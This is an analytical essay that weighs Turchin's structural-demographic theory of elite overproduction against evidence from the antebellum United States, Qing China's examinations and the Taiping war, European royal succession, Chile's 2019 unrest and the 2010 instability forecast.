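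For a time, new positions had kept pace with new elites. Between 1790 and 1837 the number of states doubled, which doubled the number of senators, and the House almost quadrupled in size. From 1837 to 1860 only seven more states joined the Union, and the House shrank from 242 members to 237. The number of ambitious northerners was rising while the number of seats barely grew. Martin Van Buren, a former president who had helped to build the Democratic Party, lost the party's nomination in 1844. Four years later he ran for the Free Soil Party, which opposed the spread of slavery. According to Turchin, many such frustrated men used the Republican Party to overthrow the established elite in 1860.

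This history is stronger than the model on positions. Turchin's model measures them by federal employees per head, which roughly doubled between 1816 and 1841 and kept rising slowly until the war. That figure does not capture a shortage of seats in Congress.

The most important objection is that the equations include neither slavery nor the South, so they would give the same curve for a country with no slaves. The South left the Union after the northern challengers had won an ordinary election, and several of the seceding states declared that they were leaving to protect slavery. The theory can accommodate the secessionists, since it counts people who were born to elite positions and fear losing them as aspirants, but in the model the pressure comes from upward mobility among city-dwellers in the North.

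The dispute over slavery was also less constant than Turchin suggests. The war with Mexico of 1846 to 1848 added a huge territory, and Congress had to decide whether to allow slavery there. The Kansas-Nebraska Act of 1854 then let settlers choose slavery in places where an earlier compromise had banned it. These events offer another explanation for why the country split when it did, one that doesn't depend on the number of millionaires. Turchin could reply that a less crowded elite would have found another compromise, as it had in 1820, which is possible but can't be shown with his model.

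Historians have also attacked an older economic account that Turchin draws on. In the 1920s Charles and Mary Beard described the Civil War as a second American revolution, in which northern capitalists took power from southern planters. Burton, in a 2006 survey that Turchin quotes, reports that modern scholars reject the idea because they find no conspiracy and no unified northern business class. Turchin answers that the Beards never alleged a conspiracy, and he concedes that northern elites were not yet united. This concession does little to weaken his explanation of the war, because that explanation relies on rivalry within the elite. Northern elites were split, with New York's cotton merchants favouring a compromise with the South and many manufacturers and railway men leaning towards the Republicans.

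The war also comes too early in Turchin's longer cycle. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), he places the peak of inequality, misery and division around 1900, about four decades after the war began. Turchin adds a shorter cycle of about fifty years to account for separate peaks of violence, one of them around 1870. But having two overlapping cycles makes it easier to find a peak near any given crisis.

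Turchin mainly wants to explain the wave of violence that began in the 1830s. He does not claim to explain the Civil War fully, since he writes that a general theory cannot account for one event with all its peculiarities. By his figures, deaths from political violence per head rose more than a hundredfold between 1820 and 1860, not counting the war. Seven city riots between 1844 and 1858 each killed ten or more people, and conflicts between immigrants and native-born Protestants caused more of the urban rioting than slavery did. A theory based on crowded cities and falling wages fits these events much better than one based on slavery.

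Only two of the seven riots took place in the four states that Turchin modelled, both in New York. Another was in Philadelphia, and the other four were in Louisville, Baltimore, Washington and New Orleans, where slavery was legal. Immigrants crowded into some of those cities too, so the explanation may still be right, but Turchin left immigration out of his equations.

### Elite births and polygyny

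Births drop out of the equation for e only if elites and commoners multiply at the same rate. Turchin makes that assumption for modern societies. If the rates differ, the equation gains a term:

de/dt = (r_e − r_c)e + μ

where r_e is the natural growth rate of the elite and r_c that of the commoners. Even a small gap matters over a long period. With no social mobility at all, an elite that outgrows the commoners by half a percent a year quadruples its share of the population in about 280 years. At 1.5 percent a year, it takes about 90.

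Ibn Khaldun, a fourteenth-century North African scholar, observed that dynasties in his region lasted about four generations. In his account, desert tribes with strong solidarity conquered the cities, grew soft and corrupt, and fell to the next tribe. In *Does History Cycle?*, Turchin attributes these cycles to elite overproduction. He thinks they took a century or less because rich men in Islamic societies often had several wives and so more sons. Cycles took two to three centuries in Christian Europe, where a man could have only one wife at a time.

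The first step has some support. *The Middle-Eastern marriage pattern?* (Kumon and Saleh, 2023) uses the Egyptian censuses of 1848 and 1868 to compare rural men in different occupations. White-collar men had more children than poorer men, and polygyny (having more than one wife) explained 45 percent of the difference. The rest came from marrying more often and marrying younger women. Polygyny therefore helped better-off men outbreed the poor, but these men were the rural middle class, not a ruling elite. The study also did not examine how long regimes lasted.

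Turchin's best evidence on the role of elite births comes from an exception to his rule, the Mamluk regime that ruled Egypt from 1250 to 1517. The Mamluks were military slaves, bought mainly from the peoples of the steppe and the Caucasus. Their sons could not become Mamluks, so the size of the elite depended on how many slaves the regime bought rather than how many children its members had. Turchin says the regime was very stable internally, survived the Black Death, and fell only to an Ottoman invasion. The case suggests that elite births threaten a regime's stability only when children can inherit a claim to their parents' rank.

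He expects the opposite in Saudi Arabia, where the founder's descendants multiply and each draws an allowance. *Does History Cycle?* gives a condition for collapse: the number of princes times their allowance exceeds oil revenue minus the money it takes to keep ordinary Saudis content. Turchin's earlier paper, *Scientific Prediction in Historical Sociology*, uses this reasoning to forecast that the kingdom's debt will become unmanageable and that the state will collapse soon afterwards. The paper compares this with a rival forecast that economic and political reform will avert the crisis. The date depends on oil prices and on quantities he could estimate only very roughly, so even many more years of calm would be weak evidence against his forecast.

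Comparing Islamic with Christian societies cannot settle whether polygyny shortens cycles, because the two differed in other ways. North African dynasties lived beside nomads who could conquer them, and Ibn Khaldun's explanation, the loss of solidarity, requires no surplus of princes. China is harder for Turchin to explain, because its wealthy men took concubines, whose sons could inherit, yet the Ming and Qing dynasties each ruled for more than 250 years. The claim comes from his book *Historical Dynamics*, which met resistance from historians. The NZ Herald quotes one critic saying that "sophisticated mathematics will not improve naive social theories". That is too harsh on the arithmetic, which correctly shows that faster breeding fills an elite sooner, but the inference to how long a regime lasts rests on few cases.

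## How blocked aspirants turn into rebels

Analysts can use Turchin's equations to estimate how many people miss out on elite positions, but not how many of them will rebel. Most never rebel, and instead take a lesser job or try again the next year. The theory must therefore also explain what turns the others against the government.

Blocked aspirants rebel partly out of resentment. People who had good reason to expect a post resent losing it more than people who never hoped for one. Aspirants also have skills a rebellion can use, such as drafting manifestos, keeping accounts and running meetings, and many know each other from years of competing for the same jobs. They risk less than the people who got those jobs, who would lose their careers if they joined a revolt that failed.

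Bai and Jia (2015), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, a draft of their study of imperial China, put most of this into a simple model. In simplified notation, a commoner joins a revolution if

p × k × (b − a) × G ≥ c

Here a is the aspirant's chance of entering the elite if the regime survives, and b is his chance if the revolution succeeds. G is the income gap between elites and commoners, p is the share of other people who join, k measures how easily people in his area can organize, and c is what he loses by joining.

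Suppose G is 100, p × k is 0.5 and c is 8. If his chance of entering the elite is 10 percent under the regime (a) and 20 percent after a revolution, joining is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5, which is less than c, so he stays at home. If the government then closes his route into the elite, so that a falls to 2 percent, joining is worth 9 and he rebels, although his income has not changed. His joining raises p slightly, which gives the next man a little more reason to follow.

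The model also suggests why aspirants might rebel when poorer people do not. A labourer has almost no chance of high office now and may not expect a better one after a revolution, in which case b − a is close to zero. He would need another motive to rebel, such as hunger. Bai and Jia accept that lost prospects also cause frustration, and they do not try to separate calculation from anger.

### Tocqueville and Huntington

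The French political writer Alexis de Tocqueville argued in 1840, in a chapter on place-hunting in the second volume of *Democracy in America*, that the number of government posts is limited while the number of people who want one keeps growing as society becomes more equal. A government that uses posts to win support will therefore end up with more applicants than it can satisfy. He feared that the applicants would eventually overturn the constitution just to free up posts for themselves.

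His better-known argument, in *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), is about expectations. France had grown more prosperous in the decades before 1789, and in his account the revolution was strongest in the regions that had improved most. He thought a bad government is in most danger when it begins to reform, because people who put up with a hardship while it seems inevitable find it intolerable once they can imagine escaping it.

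These arguments can lead to opposite advice on whether to create more government posts. New posts will calm people, at least for a while, if the problem is the number of aspirants, but if the problem is expectations, they may persuade even more people that office is within reach.

Samuel Huntington's warning about alienated graduates is part of a longer argument in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), which he expressed as three ratios. In his scheme, social frustration is social mobilization (the spread of schooling, cities and newspapers) divided by economic development. Political participation is frustration divided by people's opportunities to move up, because people who cannot get ahead in other ways turn to politics. Instability is participation divided by the strength of political institutions.

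On this account, a frustrated graduate becomes dangerous if he can neither find a career nor join a party or parliament strong enough to make use of him. Turchin's ratio of contenders to posts covers only careers. But Huntington's ratios are more a way to organize an argument than formulas for calculation, so nobody can use them to work out how many disappointed graduates a strong party could absorb.

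### China's examination and the Taiping war

China is a good place to test these ideas because, for centuries, examinations determined who entered the elite, and the government fixed the number of places. The system began in 605 and became the main route into the elite under the Ming and Qing dynasties (1368 to 1911). Candidates wrote essays on the Confucian classics at three levels. Each prefecture held the lowest examination twice every three years, and commoners who passed became licentiates. Licentiates were exempt from taxes and corporal punishment, and they earned money by teaching, advising officials and managing local affairs. Those who went on to pass the provincial and national examinations could become officials.

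At least two million men registered for each round of the lowest examination, and about 30,000 passed, or 1.5 percent. But there was no limit on age or attempts. If every candidate had the same chance each time, a man who sat the examination about thirteen times over twenty years would have an 18 percent chance of passing at least once. In practice, weaker candidates had worse chances, but they could not be sure they were weaker.

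The system also looked fair. Clerks copied out every essay so that examiners could not recognize the handwriting, and no son could inherit his father's degree. In 1781 the emperor executed 56 officials in one province for selling degrees. Preparation took time and money, which excluded many poor families, although clans often paid for a promising boy.

Hundreds of thousands of men failed the examination repeatedly, yet dynasties survived for centuries. Huang and Yang (2022) even argue, in *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism*, that the examination helped Chinese emperors stay in power longer than European rulers. A large number of failed aspirants is evidently not enough to bring down a state, at least while they think they may still succeed.

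The odds became worse under the Qing. Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues (2023), in *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China*, blame population growth for much of the deterioration. (Turchin is one of the authors, so this is not an outsider's test of his theory.) China's population rose from 125 million in 1700 to over 400 million in 1850, while the number of posts stayed roughly constant. They give these figures for the metropolitan examination in Beijing, which led to the highest degree:

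| Year | Pass rate | Degrees awarded | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1691 | 6.2% | 154 | 2,500 |
| 1742 | 5.2% | 310 | 5,993 |
| 1850 | 3.5% | 209 | 6,000 |
| 1890 | 5.5% | 328 | 6,000 |

The number of candidates for the metropolitan examination hardly changed between 1742 and 1850, because only men who had passed the provincial examination could sit it, and quotas at the lower levels limited their number. The pass rate fell because the government awarded a third fewer degrees. The number of candidates did grow at the provincial level. Beijing's provincial examination had 6,000 candidates in 1654 and 13,000 in 1874, and its pass rate fell from 4.6 to 1.8 percent.

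The government made things worse by selling more than 315,000 degrees between 1820 and 1850 to cover its costs. The share of officials who had bought their way in rose from 22 percent in 1764 to 51 percent in 1871. A man who had studied the classics for twenty years could see a merchant's son buy his way ahead of him. Candidates had rioted over bribery, scandals and cuts in quotas as early as 1657, and again in 1711, 1723, 1741 and 1750. Their odds were still comparatively good then, so they seem to have minded unfairness at least as much as long odds.

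Hong Xiuquan, a village schoolteacher from the Hakka minority in southern China, failed the civil service examination four times. After the third failure he fell ill and had visions, and he later concluded from a Christian tract that he was the younger brother of Jesus. His followers rose against the Qing in 1850, took Nanjing in 1853 and ruled much of southern China from there until 1864. More than 20 million people died in the war. The rebels held their own examinations, with their scriptures in place of the classics.

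Orlandi and colleagues write that almost all the highest Taiping leaders had failed the examinations several times. At least one important leader, the army commander Yang Xiuqing, was instead a charcoal burner with little or no schooling. Exam failure also proves little about motive, because 98.5 percent of candidates failed each time, so any movement with educated leaders would probably include some who had failed. Hong's career is better evidence that skills mattered, because he could preach, write and found an organization. His followers had their own reasons to rebel, probably including a famine that began in 1850.

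Most of the men who had passed the examinations sided with the government. Zeng Guofan, who held the highest degree, raised the army that eventually defeated the Taiping, and he chose many of his officers from the scholars of his home province. The government also enlarged the examination quotas of regions that contributed to the war effort, so it evidently thought that offering more degrees could win loyalty.

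To test the wider theory, Orlandi and colleagues combined hardship, elite competition and state deficits into one index and compared it with the number of internal wars in each of 28 decades. The index accounted for about half of the variation in that number and predicted wars best with a ten-year lag. Droughts, famines and foreign wars had no significant relationship with internal war.

This result cannot separate the effect of blocked careers from that of hardship. The index measures hardship by the number of people per unit of farmland and elite competition by the number of people per top degree, so population growth raises both. The second measure also assumes that the number of candidates grew with the population, which was not true of the metropolitan examination after 1742. The index peaked in the 1840s, but the dynasty fell in 1911, when the pass rate had partly recovered, so the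 index fits the Taiping war much better than the revolution.

### The end of the examination

On 2 September 1905 the Qing government abolished the civil service examination at every level. It had planned to phase the examination out over ten years, but Japan's victory over Russia that year persuaded the court that China needed modern schools at once. The government lacked the money for enough schools and had almost nobody to teach in them. Recruitment now favoured people with a foreign education, which few commoners could afford.

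Bai and Jia (2016) used this decision to test whether blocked aspirants rebel, with a method described in detail in their 2015 draft. They used the old quotas to estimate where people had lost most. The government had set the number of places for each of 262 prefectures in the eighteenth century and changed it only once, because of the Taiping war. Most counties had 8, 12, 15 or 20 places, roughly according to their administrative rank, and each prefecture had some extra ones. As a result, two prefectures with the same population could have very different numbers of places. Young men in prefectures with more places per head had had better chances, so they lost more in 1905.

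To measure participation, Bai and Jia traced the home prefectures of 1,277 members of revolutionary organizations between 1900 and 1906. They then estimated

R = β × ln(quota/population) × Post + controls

where R is 1 if anyone from the prefecture joined in a given year and 0 otherwise, and Post is 1 in 1905 and 1906 and 0 in earlier years. The controls remove permanent differences between prefectures and anything that affected a whole province in a particular year. What remains is whether participation rose more after the abolition in places with generous quotas.

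With all the controls, β is about 0.11. Doubling the places per head adds about 0.7 to the logarithm, so a prefecture with twice as many places per head became 7.7 percentage points more likely to produce a revolutionary in a given year. This is a large effect, since the average probability was 16 percent. Prefectures with generous quotas were also more likely to have an early uprising in 1911, by about 5 percentage points for a doubling. That comparison is weaker because there is no earlier period to compare with, and with more controls the estimate is only just distinguishable from zero.

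Prefectures with generous quotas may also have had something else that makes people rebel. To test this, Bai and Jia checked the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to 1901, an uprising of mostly landless peasants against foreigners and Christians, and found that quotas did not predict where it happened. They also used the fact that counties usually formed around rivers, so a prefecture with many small rivers tended to have more counties and therefore a larger quota. When they used only the differences in quotas that came from rivers, and from short-lived swings in examination results before the quota system began, the estimated effect was about twice as large.

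A harder problem is that the largest revolutionary organization, the Revolutionary Alliance, was founded in August 1905, only weeks before the abolition, so recruitment would have jumped that autumn anyway. Bai and Jia checked monthly records and found that quotas had no significant relationship with who joined in July and August, but did from September. This check is useful, though two months is a short period for comparison.

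They also considered other reasons why the abolition might have caused unrest:

- The state might have grown weaker, with the abolition as a symptom. But tax revenue did not change differently in provinces with generous quotas.
- Men who already held degrees might have led the resistance. Yet the number of top graduates and high officials from a prefecture did not explain participation, and established families found it easier to adapt because they could send their sons abroad.
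- Modern education might have spread revolutionary ideas. Prefectures that sent more students to Japan did produce more revolutionaries, as Huntington would have expected, but this was as true before 1905 as after it.

This leaves commoners who had hoped to pass, and some evidence supports that reading. In 1904, quotas strongly predicted where newly qualified candidates for high office came from, but by 1907 the relationship was weaker and no longer statistically significant. The abolition also had less effect in prefectures where people spoke several dialects, which fits the idea that aspirants need to organize.

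The study lacks information about the individuals, and nobody knows how many of the 1,277 had ever studied for the examination. Bai and Jia found biographies for 63 leaders of the Revolutionary Alliance. Of the 32 with only a traditional education, 12 had joined a revolutionary group before 1905 and 20 joined afterwards. Of the 31 with some modern education, 17 joined before and 14 after. This is the pattern one would expect if lost careers mattered, but the numbers are small.

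The result also supports elite overproduction less than it first appears to. In 1904, an analyst who judged danger by the number of people per place would have picked the prefectures with the fewest places, but after the abolition the prefectures with the most places produced more revolutionaries. Turchin could reply that the government had cut the number of places to zero, which left the largest surplus where the most people had been preparing. This is reasonable, but it means the danger came from a government decision rather than a slow build-up of aspirants.

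### When too few heirs cause a war

Royal succession also helps separate the effect of the number of contenders from the effect of the rules for choosing between them. A throne is the purest positional good, since only one person can have it. If the number of contenders were what mattered, a king with many sons should be in more danger than a king with one.

*Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell 2014) argues that kings faced two dangers over the succession. If nobody knew who would come next, nobles had little reason to stay loyal to an ageing king who could not promise them anything after his death. But if he named an heir, the heir had a reason to get rid of the king. Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, reduces both problems because everyone knows who the heir is, and he is usually young enough to wait.

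Kokkonen and Sundell compared 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and found that fewer lost their thrones under primogeniture than under other rules. Some kingdoms elected their kings from within the royal family, which left the outcome uncertain. Others passed the crown from brother to brother. Like primogeniture, this rule was clear, but the next in line was often nearly as old as the king and risked dying before his turn came. An heir therefore needs a reason to wait as well as a clear rule.

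States that adopted primogeniture may have been more stable to begin with, and many kinds of violence declined in Europe over those centuries. A study that Opalo (2020) quotes in *Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* partly addresses this problem by examining kings' natural deaths, because rebels do not control their timing. In 28 states over 800 years, such deaths substantially raised the risk of civil war, but much less where the crown was hereditary.

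A shortage of heirs could be worse than a surplus. In medieval Europe, close male relatives had a clear claim to the throne, but the rules barely covered daughters, their sons or distant cousins, so when a king left no close male relative, several people with doubtful claims could come forward. Acharya and Lee (2019), in *Path Dependence in European Development*, found that regions whose rulers had plenty of male heirs suffered fewer internal wars and coups and are richer today. The number of illegitimate sons, who could not inherit, does not predict present-day wealth, which suggests that legitimate heirs mattered because they settled the succession, not merely because their fathers were healthy.

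Their main example is Paris. The Capetian dynasty ruled there from 987 to 1316 without a break in the male line, while wars of succession ruined Naples, which had once been the richer city. But Charles IV of France died without a son in 1328, and the rival claims of his cousin Philip and his nephew Edward III of England became one of the causes of the Hundred Years' War.

Other royal relatives also seem to have helped. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that in 27 European monarchies, kings with more relatives were less likely to lose their thrones, and that male relatives also lowered the risk of civil war. *Sons and Lovers* (Wang, 2018) argues that Chinese emperors stayed in power longer than European kings partly because Chinese marriage customs gave them a steady supply of sons. That argument is hard to reconcile with Turchin's view that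 polygyny shortens the life of regimes, though a dynasty whose emperors reign for a long time does not necessarily last long itself.

There can be several contenders even when there are few heirs. When the French king died without a son in 1328, two of his relatives had plausible claims to the throne. The succession rule made them rivals, but it would have excluded both if the king had left a son. The Chinese examination worked in a similar way on a far larger scale, since it settled who had won among millions of men and gave the losers a reason to wait.

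Clear rules of succession do not prevent every kind of elite conflict, because they settle only who gets the throne. England already practised primogeniture when its nobles fought the Wars of the Roses. Among landowning families, the same custom produces younger sons without estates, who then need positions in the army, the church or government. A rule can therefore bring peace at the top and add to the number of aspirants just below it. (Why rivals with a disputed claim fight instead of striking a bargain is a separate question.)

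### Chile in 2019

In October 2019, protests by secondary school students in Santiago grew into the worst unrest in Chile since the return of democracy. Observers counted 3,300 protest actions in three months, nine times as many as in the preceding decade. Real income per head had doubled in 25 years, and the share of people in poverty had fallen from 38.6 percent to about 8. This fits Tocqueville's argument that revolt can follow improving conditions.

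*Squeezed from the top* (Muñoz-Rodríguez, Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) covers 1938 to 2019 and tests whether structural-demographic theory can explain this unrest as well as the 1973 coup and the 1980s protests against the Pinochet dictatorship. Its measure of unrest is based on events such as riots, strikes and assassinations, drawn from more than 30 sources and weighted by how common each type was in its period.

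Their measure of popular pressure rises when the median income lags behind GDP per head and when more people are young or live in cities. Pressure on the state depends on government spending relative to revenue, and on distrust, which they infer from how much money people hold in cash instead of in banks. They measure elite pressure with Turchin's formula, in which a larger elite with a lower average income counts as more competition. They define the elite as everyone who earned more than the average income of the top 5 percent, which was 1.3 to 1.9 percent of the people in their data.

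They let the data decide how much weight each factor should have:

| Factor | Exponent | Rise in predicted stress if the factor doubles |
|---|---|---|
| State finances and distrust | 0.54 | 45% |
| Popular pressure | 0.36 | 28% |
| Elite pressure | 0.07 | 5% |

The first two results are statistically strong, but the elite result is not (p = 0.42), and the true effect could easily be zero. The model explains about 55 percent of the variation in unrest with all three factors and 53 percent without the elite factor. The model without it also scores slightly better on the usual measure that penalizes unnecessary complexity. These results fall well short of supporting the study's title or its conclusion that elite overproduction is one of the main drivers of instability in Chile.

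Muñoz-Rodríguez and colleagues also compare the three crises. Elite pressure was rising before 1973, when unrest led to a coup, and before 2019, when unrest led to an opening for constitutional change. It was falling in the 1980s, when protests left the dictatorship in place. Elite pressure may affect what protests achieve more than whether people protest. The researchers say it is too early to conclude this from so few events, and they do not claim to have established causes.

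The weak result could be due to their measure, which captured how crowded the elite was but largely missed the people trying to enter it. A state-backed loan scheme greatly increased university enrolment from the mid-2000s, and the authors argue that the economy could not absorb all the new graduates. But graduates who fail to find good jobs do not earn enough to count as elite in the study's data.

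### Careers or hardship?

To separate the effect of blocked careers from that of general hardship, a researcher needs a case in which people's career prospects worsened but their living standards did not. The abolition of China's civil service exam in 1905 comes closest. It did not affect the harvest, and the prefectures that lost the most from it were, if anything, more prosperous, so poverty is unlikely to explain why they produced more revolutionaries.

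Even there, anger over blocked prospects cannot be fully separated from anger over lost income. Teaching was one of the main ways licentiates made a living, and much of it consisted of preparing boys for the examination. When the examination ended, many tutors presumably lost pupils and income, which may have angered some of the new revolutionaries. Bai and Jia tested whether the prospects of established elites mattered, but they had no figures on what teachers earned.

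Their evidence is also about activists. A list of 1,277 names can show where organizers came from, but not why soldiers in Wuchang mutinied in October 1911 and set off the revolution, or why so many provinces followed. Hardship may well have been decisive at that stage. This is compatible with the theory, in which counter-elites need a discontented public to follow them.

Bai and Jia show fairly convincingly that people can turn to revolution when a government suddenly takes away a career they had good reason to hope for. Elite overproduction usually describes a slower process, in which the route to such a career stays open but becomes more crowded every decade. China's examination was crowded for centuries, and most of the men who failed it went home and studied for the next one.

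## The political stress index and its record

To test whether pressure builds up before a revolution, Goldstone first tried to measure it in England. In his 1991 book, he combined three quantities into one number, the political stress index, written Ψ (the Greek letter psi). They represented the government's shortage of money, competition within the elite, and the readiness of ordinary people to join a revolt, which he called mass mobilization potential.

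### England before the civil war

Goldstone judged the crown's finances by its debts, its borrowing and its quarrels with taxpayers. He measured elite competition by enrolment at Oxford and Cambridge, reasoning that families send more sons to university when more young men are competing for places in the church, the law and the government. His measure of mass mobilization potential combined real wages, the growth of towns and the number of young people.

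In England, all the pressures that the political stress index measures got worse in the century before 1640. The population nearly doubled, and prices rose faster than wages. London grew from about 60,000 people to more than 300,000. University admissions peaked in the 1630s at a level they did not reach again until the nineteenth century. Charles I ruled without Parliament from 1629 and raised money through levies that many landowners considered illegal. The index was low for most of the sixteenth century, rose steeply in the decades before civil war broke out in 1642, and fell afterwards.

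Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, call the index a leading indicator of the war, meaning that it rose beforehand. Goldstone, however, knew when the war began before he decided what to measure. Turchin and Korotayev concede that the theory's first tests were partly circular, because he had used the same data to build it.

The economist Timur Kuran raised a similar objection in a 1992 review, which Ortmans, Mazzeo and colleagues (2017) discuss in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960*. Kuran thought Goldstone explained the historical record far better than his rivals did, but blurred the difference between explaining and predicting. Once a revolution has happened, the facts that fit it are easier to notice. Someone trying to measure the danger to the English crown in 1600 might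 have counted Catholics or Spanish ships instead of students.

Many historians of the period reject Goldstone's account for a different reason. Since the 1970s, revisionists such as Conrad Russell have argued that the English monarchy was not heading for collapse in the 1630s. In Russell's account, the trouble came from ruling three kingdoms with different churches. Charles tried to impose a new prayer book on Scotland in 1637, the Scots rebelled, and in 1640 he had to recall Parliament to pay for an army. Ireland rebelled in 1641, and king and Parliament then fell out over who should command the troops. John Morrill called the English conflict the last of Europe's wars of religion, and neither his explanation nor Russell's depends on how many gentlemen's sons were looking for a post.

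Goldstone can answer with his distinction between pressure and trigger. The prayer book may have been the trigger, but a king with more money and more support among the gentry might have beaten the Scots without Parliament's help. This is plausible, and the fiscal part seems sound. But the revisionists can also explain why Charles ran out of money and support when he did, and one civil war is not enough evidence to settle which account is right.

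The elite part of the English index is weaker. Enrolment figures show how many young men were studying, but not how many posts were available, and many gentlemen's sons spent a year or two at a college for polish and then went home to their estates. The figures are also a poor guide to whether competition eased after 1640. Oxford was the king's headquarters for most of the war, and few families would send a son to study in a garrison town, so enrolment would have dropped even if just as many people had wanted posts.

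### Turchin's formula

Turchin kept Goldstone's three factors but changed how he calculated them:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

MMP = (1/w) × (N_urb/N) × A

EMP = (1/ε) × E/(sN)

SFD = (Y/G) × D

Mass mobilization potential (MMP) rises when the relative wage (w) falls, when more of the population lives in towns (N_urb/N), and when more of it is aged 20 to 29 (A). Elite mobilization potential (EMP) is the number of elites per government post, divided by their relative income. State fiscal distress (SFD) is the national debt (Y) as a share of GDP (G), multiplied by public distrust of the state (D). For the United States, D is the share of people who tell the Pew Research Center that they trust the government in Washington only some of the time or never.

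The index has no natural scale. Turchin leaves out constants because he is interested only in how Ψ changes over time, so no particular value marks the point at which a state breaks down. An analyst can use the index to compare the United States in 1970 with the United States in 2010, but not to tell whether the United States is in more danger than Poland.

Debt is a questionable measure of fiscal distress. Charles I owed far less, relative to the size of the economy, than British governments did in the eighteenth century, partly because few people would lend to him. A large debt can mean that lenders trust a government. Georgescu (2023) makes this point about the United States in *The structural-demographic theory revisited*. Investors treat US bonds as a safe haven, and the government's borrowing costs fell for decades after 1980 while its debt grew. The share of Americans who thought cutting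 the budget deficit should be a top priority also fell, from 72 percent in 2013 to 48 percent in 2019.

### Why multiply?

Turchin multiplies the three factors to get Ψ, so a rise in one increases the effect of the others. If each rises by half, Ψ grows to about 3.4 times its earlier value (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5). If any factor is zero, so is Ψ. He presents multiplication as an assumption, but the obvious argument for it is that the theory requires all three troubles at once, and a sum could be high with only one or two.

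Stachowiak and Pasek, who calculated the index for Poland, defend multiplying its three factors more modestly, as a reasonable starting point when nobody has a fundamental theory of unrest. Multiplication gives the factors equal weight, and a tenfold change in any one of them changes the index tenfold if the others stay the same.

But multiplying the factors does not really capture the idea that all three troubles must occur together. The table compares the product with two alternatives, the average of the factors and the lowest factor. Each factor starts at 1.

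| Change | Product | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rise by half | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| One quadruples, two stay the same | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| One doubles, one halves, one stays the same | 1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Two double, one falls to zero | 0 | 1.3 | 0 |

Turchin's formula assigns more stress to a country where debt quadruples and nothing else changes than to one where wages, elites and public finances all deteriorate together, which is the reverse of the theory's claim. Using the lowest of the three factors instead of multiplying them would fit the verbal argument better, since the index would then be high only if all three were. The rule that a zero in any factor makes the whole index zero hardly matters in practice, because no large country has zero debt or complete trust in its government.

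The index also assumes that its three factors carry equal weight. The general formula would give each factor an exponent, and Turchin in effect sets all three to 1. The Chilean study described earlier estimated the exponents from data and found 0.07 for elites, which almost removes elites from the formula.

The factors are also not independent. The relative wage, w, is an explicit term in MMP, but in Turchin's model it also determines the number of elites and their income. In the earlier worked example, w fell from 1 to 0.8 and stayed there for twenty years. MMP rises by 25 percent as a result. The elite share of the population doubles and relative elite income falls from 50 to 30, so EMP rises 3.3-fold. Together these changes multiply Ψ by about 4.2, though debt and trust have not changed. Most of the increase comes from EMP, for which Turchin calculated elite numbers and incomes instead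 of observing them.

### The forecast for 2020

In a one-page letter in *Nature* in February 2010, Turchin predicted growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next ten years. He published the details of the American model in 2013.

The forecast went against the trend, which suggested that unrest would keep falling. Riots and demonstrations in the large Western countries had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country. In 2011 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence had fallen over both the long and short run.

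Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which records conflict in more than 200 countries. They used its data on anti-government demonstrations (peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people against the government or its policies) and riots (violent clashes or demonstrations of more than 100 people). They left out purges, revolutions and major government crises because these are too rare in Western democracies to analyse. To check the archive, they compared its American riots from 1920 to 2010 with Turchin's own database of political violence. The two differed in detail but had the same broad ups and downs.

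The annual number of demonstrations and riots in the United States rose about tenfold after 2010. Britain had a similar rise from very low numbers, and unrest also increased in France, Italy and Spain. The data ended in 2018, and Turchin and Korotayev finished their analysis in January 2020, before the pandemic and the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. They concluded that the forecast was accurate.

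The forecast was right about the direction of unrest. It is harder to say whether the reasoning behind it was right, because other reasoning would have led to the same forecast.

One of these is Turchin's own fifty-year cycle of political violence, which he does not count as part of structural-demographic theory. American political violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so the next peak was due around 2020. Turchin and Korotayev say they left the cycle out of the forecast and that it would only have made the outlook worse. But someone who believed in the cycle and had never heard of elite overproduction would have predicted the same decade.

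An even simpler method, counting the years since the last outbreak, would have worked just as well as the index in this case. Turchin and Korotayev advise against forecasting this way, and their index is meant to do better. But they also write that peaceful periods of 25 to 50 years are very common in history and have always given way to violent ones in the cases that historians have studied in detail. Unrest was also so low in 2010 that it had much more room to rise than to fall.

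The European half of the forecast is a problem for the mechanism. In 2010 Turchin had a model of the United States but none of any European country, and by 2020 Britain was the only European country with a full model. Unrest rose in all five countries at about the same time, although their earlier peaks had come in different decades. Slow pressures that depend on each country's wages, elites and debts would not normally reach a critical level in five places at once. An obvious alternative is a shared shock, such as the 2008 financial crisis and the austerity that followed. Protesters also copied each other across borders, and social media made it easier to organize. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that modern countries are too closely connected to count as independent cases, and that the index ignores foreign influences.

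A defender could say that the pressures explain why the shock had such a large effect. One could test this by checking whether countries with a low index stayed calm during the same crisis.

Structural-demographic theory is supposed to explain civil wars and revolutions, but the tenfold rise in American unrest consists mostly of legal protest. Riots outnumbered demonstrations during the peak of the late 1960s, whereas after 2010 peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots. Legal protest is far from state breakdown, and in a democracy it may even help to prevent it.

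### What happens when elites are measured

Georgescu, an economist at the European Central Bank, tested the theory's links one at a time with American data. She accepts that it has some support for pre-industrial societies but concludes that three of its predictions fail for industrial ones.

Turchin argues that an oversupply of workers has held down the relative wage, but Georgescu cites a study that points mainly to automation. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by age, sex, education, race and place of birth. They found that automation accounted for 63 percent of the differences in how the groups' wages changed between 1980 and 2016, and labour supply for about 11 percent. They estimate that automation also explains about half of the fall in labour's share of output. Georgescu also points to trade with China, which eliminated two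 million or more manufacturing jobs, and, to a lesser extent, the decline of trade unions.

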